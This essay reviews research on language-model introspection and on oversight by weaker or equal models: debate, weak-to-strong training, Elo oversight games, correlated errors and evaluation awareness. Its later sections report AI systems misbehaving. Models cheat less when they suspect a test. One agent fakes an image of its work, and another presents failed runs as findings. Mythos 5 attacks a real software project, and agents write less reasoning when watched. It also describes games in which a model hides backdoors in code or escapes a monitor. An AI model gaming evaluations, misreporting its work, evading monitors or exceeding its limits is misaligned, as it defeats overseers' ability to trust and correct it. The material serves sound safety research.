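Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, studied explanations of a model's internals instead of its answers. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in it, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and put one into an examiner model's input in place of a word. The examiner then described the kind of text that activates the feature, having learned to do so from labels that an automated method had written for other features.

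The table shows how well each examiner did after training. The first score measures how closely the examiner's descriptions of new features agreed with the existing labels. The second score is for whole activations, which have no labels. It is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity a description implies and the activity Li and colleagues measured.

| Examiner of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
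|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a better translation of the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No model: copy the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

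The subject explained itself better than a model with almost nine times as many weights explained it. Much of the larger model's difficulty came from converting the subject's activations into its own format, lists of 8,192 numbers, which required an extra component. When Li and colleagues trained that component beforehand to match the two models' activations, the larger model's score on features rose by ten points. On whole activations, it still did worse than copying the nearest label.

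Llama-3-8B, however, explained its successor as well as the successor explained itself. Li and colleagues found that an examiner's score generally rose with the similarity between its activations and the subject's. By one measure, the similarity was 97 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 85 per cent for the Instruct version, 21 per cent for the 70B model with the better translation, and almost zero for Qwen3-8B. The examiners' scores on whole activations fall in the same order. Being the same model seems to help because it guarantees a shared internal format, and a closely related model has nearly the same format.

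Results were similar for a second subject model, Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma's features, Gemma itself scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, but Gemma's Instruct version scored 57.1. That version had learned to answer questions, which evidently mattered more than the small changes to its activations.

Li and colleagues also tried two tasks about cause and effect. In one, they replaced part of a model's activity with activity from another prompt, and the examiner had to predict the new output. Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly 64.0 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's 54.1 per cent of the time. On Llama's output, Llama scored 48.6 per cent and Qwen 41.7 per cent. In the other task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the examiner had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent on itself, and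 Llama scored 58.1 per cent on Qwen. Llama scored 63.8 per cent on itself, and Qwen scored 56.7 per cent on Llama. Before training, Qwen scored only 8.9 per cent on its own answers, so whatever access it had to its own workings was of little use without training.

The feature scores depend on the quality of the labels. Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found the examiner entirely at fault in only about 27 cases. In more than 40, the original label was vague or wrong.

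### Whether the examiner's size matters

None of these results shows quality falling sharply when examiner and subject have equal capacity, measured by the number of weights, or declining gradually as the examiner gets smaller relative to the subject. Among the 8-billion-weight examiners, scores on whole activations ranged from 21 to 50, so something other than size made most of the difference. Similarity is the best candidate.

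*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explain themselves better. Models were asked to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often these explanations were faithful, though the rise must slow as the rate nears 100 per cent. Because each model explains itself, the explainer and the model being explained grow together. If explaining an equal became harder as minds grew, scores should fall with size, but they rose. However, larger models are also better at following instructions and writing explanations, which could hide a fall.

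A cleaner experiment would take models of many sizes from one family, give each an equally good translation of one subject's activations, and train them all on the same labels. Li and colleagues tried only one larger examiner, and they list the effect of capacity as a question for future work. Even that cleaner experiment might not reveal the limit in the informal argument, because an examiner can write a few words about one feature without having room for a full model of its subject.

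### What would count as privileged access

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds. Other people have to judge from your behaviour whether you're hungry, but you can tell without observing it. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* adapts the idea to language models. A model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than another model explains it, when both have the same resources for training and running and the other model is given the first one's inputs and outputs.

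Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, under which the model's method must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare weaker standards to showing a patient a thermometer reading taken during sleep. The patient can then correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Self-simulation might also fail the stricter standard, because an overseer who is allowed to run the model can find the second character of its answer with a single short run.

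Their experiment concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and those told to write a factual one answered "low", whatever the real setting. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no more accurately than one another's. This is a weak test of access to internal states because software normally applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so the words that come out may be the only evidence of the temperature available to the network.

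*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models can report knowledge that is certainly inside the network. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure directly which of two sentences gets the higher one. They can also ask the model which is the better English sentence. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

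Song, Mahowald and Hu compared 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Stated preferences matched measured ones weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25 for grammar. The match was generally better when one model's stated preferences were compared with a similar model's measured ones, but comparing a model with itself gave no extra benefit. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result.

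This suggests a simpler account of the self-advantage. Models with similar training data and tendencies give similar answers, and each model is most similar to itself, so it could predict itself best without any introspection. Binder and colleagues compared models from different families or generations, so their main experiment can't rule this out. Li and colleagues' results with Llama-3-8B fit it well. However, Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models for the task, and the models in both studies that found an advantage needed training first.

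### Attempts to separate access from similarity

Experiments published in 2026, however, suggest that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a subject model's own explanations helped a third model predict the subject's behaviour. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But all the other models came from different families, so a model from the subject's own family might have done just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have this privileged access, based on tests designed to exclude inference from outside.

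*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the reverse. Models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways in future. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, reached 0.28 from the same records. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

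Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code, it gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. The training worked, including on new kinds of prompt. The researchers don't claim that this took privileged access. A different model might have learned to make the same predictions from the same data.

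The best evidence against the similarity account comes from *Introspective Coupling* (2026), in which a model was trained on explanations of its original behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, and the model's explanations ended up fitting its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. A second model, trained on explanations of the changed model, matched those explanations 78.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the changed model did when explaining itself. The result fits self-simulation but is hard to explain by shared habits, because the first model's training data described its old behaviour.

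Together, these studies suggest that a model has some advantage over an outsider when it can work out its answer internally and then report something about it. When the question is about the model's general tendencies, an outsider with a good record of its behaviour can do as well or better.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed Claude's internal state, so the correct report didn't depend on any record of behaviour. He first recorded Claude's activity when it was about to discuss a particular word, such as "dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and used the difference to represent the concept. He then added this difference to Claude's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

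A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models falsely reported one. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, raised many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms.

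The injection did not make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so its effect was not just a general bias toward "yes". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, the models' success had little to do with their general ability.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the test on open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also detected some injections and seldom raised false alarms, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything. Singh and colleagues then added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Both successful models often reported these as injections. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither could reliably tell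 altered prompts from injections.

The models may therefore have detected that something was unusual without representing what had happened to them. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that flags activity above a certain level could also detect injections, and nobody would call that introspection. But such a rule could not name the injected concept, whereas Claude sometimes did. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude itself because they had no access to its internals.

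Training greatly improves detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which training a small LoRA adapter raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent, with 71.2 per cent of unfamiliar concepts named correctly and no false alarms. This shows that a model can learn to report some changes to its own activity, but the training may have created a mechanism just for this task, so untrained models may not have had the ability.

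### Accurate predictions from a wrong account

Even a self-report that predicts every answer can be wrong about how the model gets them. Suppose the small transformer that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock could talk, and described its method as "I add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". That rule gives the right answer for every pair, but the network gets its answers by combining cosines and sines.

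People make the same kind of mistake. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which reading certain words changed people's answers to later questions. The participants were poor at guessing which words had affected them. Outside observers made much the same guesses, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory of how minds work. A language model's training text contains many such theories, so its explanations of itself may draw on them too.

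*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes the computation that produces an answer from the one that produces the explanation. A model may mention a hint in its explanation only because the hint is still in the text, where anyone can read it. To show that the explanation depends on how the hint affected the answer, researchers have to intervene inside the network and check that the explanation changes accordingly. Qwen's 83.4 per cent on the hint task doesn't establish this, because Qwen might have learned a separate rule about which questions hints tend to affect.

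Lindsey's injections come closer, since they change the internal state directly and the report changes with it. But he could check only whether Claude detected an injection and named the concept correctly, so the experiments support only those parts of its reports. Claude also described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey says it may have made up such details.

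The opposite failure also occurs, in which information about a model's internals doesn't help predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of other models' behaviour and asked which edits to the prompt would change it. They then let it use three tools that read those models' activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues had found the causes by editing the prompts and running the models again, which an overseer can do without access to their internals.

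## Experiments on supervision by weaker or equal models

A model and its close relatives were the best at describing the model's internal features. A supervisor, by contrast, has to decide whether an answer is right or a piece of work is sound, and the subject may be trying to mislead it. Researchers have also varied the ability of both sides much more systematically in experiments on supervision than in those on explanation.

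### Oversight as a game between rated players

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which predict how often one player will beat another. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the system to oversight. In each of their games, one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something, and language models play both. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard should win with probability

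1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. A Guard rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven.

Every model played both roles against the others, so each has two ratings per game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly.

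A counting game fitted this pattern. Players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16, because the opponent can't add the 5 needed to reach the next target. The models had to write programs that play the game. Above a minimum level of ability, more capable models wrote better programs, until they found this strategy and could not improve further.

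Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to four games that are more like real oversight. The last column of the table estimates how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of higher general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly killing them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
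| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks by far the best, but a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, since the strongest model in the study was rated only 274 points above the weakest.

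In Backdoor Code, a Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better programmers, not because they were better at deceiving the Guard. Once a Houdini had produced a fault that worked, its general ability made no difference to whether the Guard noticed it. In Debate and Wargames, the Guard's own ability mattered more than the gap between the two models' abilities.

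The Wargames result depends heavily on a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated each story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It tended to reuse ideas, and 12 per cent of the games included a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate.

These fits show no special effect when the two sides have equal general ratings. The side whose line is higher at that point is more likely to win. But the method could hardly have revealed a special problem with equals, because a fit with only one rating per role for each model can't capture a model doing unusually badly against a copy of itself.

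### Chains of supervisors

A large capability gap between supervisor and model might be easier to handle in stages. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the Guards' chances of winning at each stage.

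In one of their examples, the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 300 points above it in the game. Both sides gain one point in the game for every point of general ability. A Houdini with the same general rating as its Guard is therefore 200 points behind in the game, which favours the Guards. With *n* equal stages, the Houdini's general lead at each stage is 500/*n*, and its lead in the game is 500/*n* − 200. The formula for ratings then gives these results:

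| Stages | Houdini's lead in each game | Guard's chance in each game | Chance of winning every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Oversight works best with two stages, but even then it fails more than four times in five. Adding stages makes each game easier for the Guard, whose chance of winning it approaches 76 per cent as the two sides become equal. But it also adds games that the Guard could lose. A long chain of near-equals is therefore almost certain to fail at some stage, even though the supervisor has the advantage at every one. Chains work far better in games that favour the Guard more strongly.

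The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, and Engels and colleagues accept that real ones may not be. They also point out that the overall risk of failure grows if overseers have to repeat the process. A chain that succeeds 99% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 uses.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by supplying its training answers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Many of the answers were wrong, and GPT-4 could have learned to copy the mistakes, but it did better than the weaker model. The researchers called this effect *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

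The experiments measured how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's potential accuracy the student recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 90 per cent of the time after training on correct answers. If the student reaches 75 per cent after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. When the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even against the teacher's, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to what overseers want models to learn.

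The likely explanation is that GPT-4 could already do the language tasks, and the poor answers were enough to show it which task to do. That is encouraging for supervisors weaker than the models they supervise. But the experiment gave GPT-4 no incentive to hide its abilities, and a student model that can predict its teacher's mistakes may learn to reproduce them.

### Debate and the information gap

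The theory of debate concerns judges less able than the debaters, but the first experiments with language models mostly gave the judge less information instead. The debaters had read a long story that the judge had not, and they could quote passages from it.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges in this position answered 84 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker models answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent without help.

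An information gap is easier to close than a gap in ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can learn the decisive fact from one quotation, but seeing every line of a proof may not help a judge who can't follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap in 2024, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both sides had the same information.

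Engels and colleagues also withheld source texts from their judges, but their main debate results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions. More capable judges did better on TruthfulQA and on two other question sets, but only slightly better on a fourth. Each set contributed only 20 questions, so these differences may be due to chance.

### Critics and graders

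Leike's hope that AI critics can help people find flaws has some experimental support. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT, which is close to supervision by an equal. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

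More recent evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects, such as building a 3D model or editing a video. People compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the test, also tried AI graders. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, the center calibrated the graders on older models, and they then overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5.

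The graders still ranked the models roughly correctly, so they could help someone choose between two models but not decide whether either model's work was good enough to use.

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and the only way to discover this was to open the model and inspect its geometry. That takes the same skill with specialist software as the project itself. Checking such work is not much easier than doing it, and a grader with the same weaknesses as the worker can't check it well.

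In the same round of tests, a second AI agent acted as a critic before the work was submitted. It played a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending them back for correction until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this turned extra spending into better work. The top score rose from 4.17 to 16.1 per cent. But the models were also new, and the leading one, Claude Fable 5, had three times the others' budget, so the figures don't show how much the critic contributed.

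### Mistakes that equals share

Suppose a subject and its checker each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person looks into every disagreement. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one question in 100, and the check misses a tenth of the subject's mistakes. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the check misses all of them. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 questions in 100, and the check misses more than half of the subject's mistakes.

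A weaker checker can do better than that. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time but its mistakes are independent of the subject's, it misses only a fifth of the subject's mistakes. It also raises more false alarms, about 18 for every 100 questions instead of 4.5. For an overseer with time to investigate them, a less capable but different supervisor may be safer than an equal that tends to make the same mistakes as the subject.

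Goel and colleagues measured this kind of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce. The researchers compared one judge, Gemma-2-27B, with 33 other models on about 8,700 multiple-choice questions.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, students gained more when their knowledge differed more from their teachers'. Most worryingly, more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that continues, overseers will find it harder to get an independent second opinion when they most depend on one.

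A model that closely resembles its subject may be good at explaining the subject's internal activity, but it is also likely to share the subject's blind spots.

The extreme case is a model judging its own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that misses a flaw while producing its work may also miss it when judging that work. Familiarity may also contribute to the preference. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. Removing the author's name wouldn't prevent this.

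*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests that an equally capable reviewer might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra reviewing the experiment might have accepted the finding for the same reason. A person who knew to check the token limit could have caught the mistake without being cleverer than the model.

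### Subjects that recognise a test

Even an excellent supervisor can only judge the behaviour it sees. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same whether or not one suspects a test. A model with both properties is no problem for an examiner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that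 a monitor was watching. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

The 96 per cent figure is the share of tests in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it believed this or acted on it. The figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work, which depends on how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of tests and 95 per cent of real tasks, it would have almost no way to treat them differently.

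Anthropic reported that, judging by the model's internal activity, test awareness shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes a figure of about 29 per cent for an older model, Mythos Preview, but that measures how often the model privately considered that it might be in a test. None of these figures measures how much worse or better the model would have behaved without the suspicion, which is cheema's complaint.

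One small experiment tried to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports putting models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat, then adding a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

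Fable 5.2 also seemed remarkably honest on a wider set of such tests, cheating about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The work took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, anyone who had relied on the test scores alone would have thought the model much more honest than the programming task suggests. Even the 34 per cent may be too low, since Fable 5.2 might have suspected it was being tested when the extra line was absent.

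A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An examiner therefore can't assume that a model always behaves worse in real use than in tests, or correct every test result in the same direction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nobody would get hurt.

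A model that stops cheating when it recognizes that it is being tested on a benchmark resembles people who hear a prediction of what they will choose and then choose something else. In both cases, the examiner's activity partly determines what the subject does.

But a model that behaves well only in tests has a much easier task than Scriven's chooser, who had to reconstruct her predictor's whole calculation. The model only has to distinguish tests from other situations, without predicting what its examiner will conclude. If the test materials are clumsy, even a model much weaker than its examiner may be able to do this.

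The failure is also easier to repair, because no diagonal argument guarantees that a model can always recognise a test. If examiners could make a test that the model couldn't distinguish from real work, the model would have to behave the same way in both. Examiners could also alter the model's internal signs of suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether its behaviour changes.

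A weaker examiner will find such a test harder to make, because a scenario that looks realistic to the examiner may contain clues that it isn't real, which only the model notices. The examiner can partly avoid this problem by copying the opening of a real task from its records instead of inventing one. The copy is as realistic as the original until the model does something the record doesn't cover. After that, the examiner has to invent what happens next.
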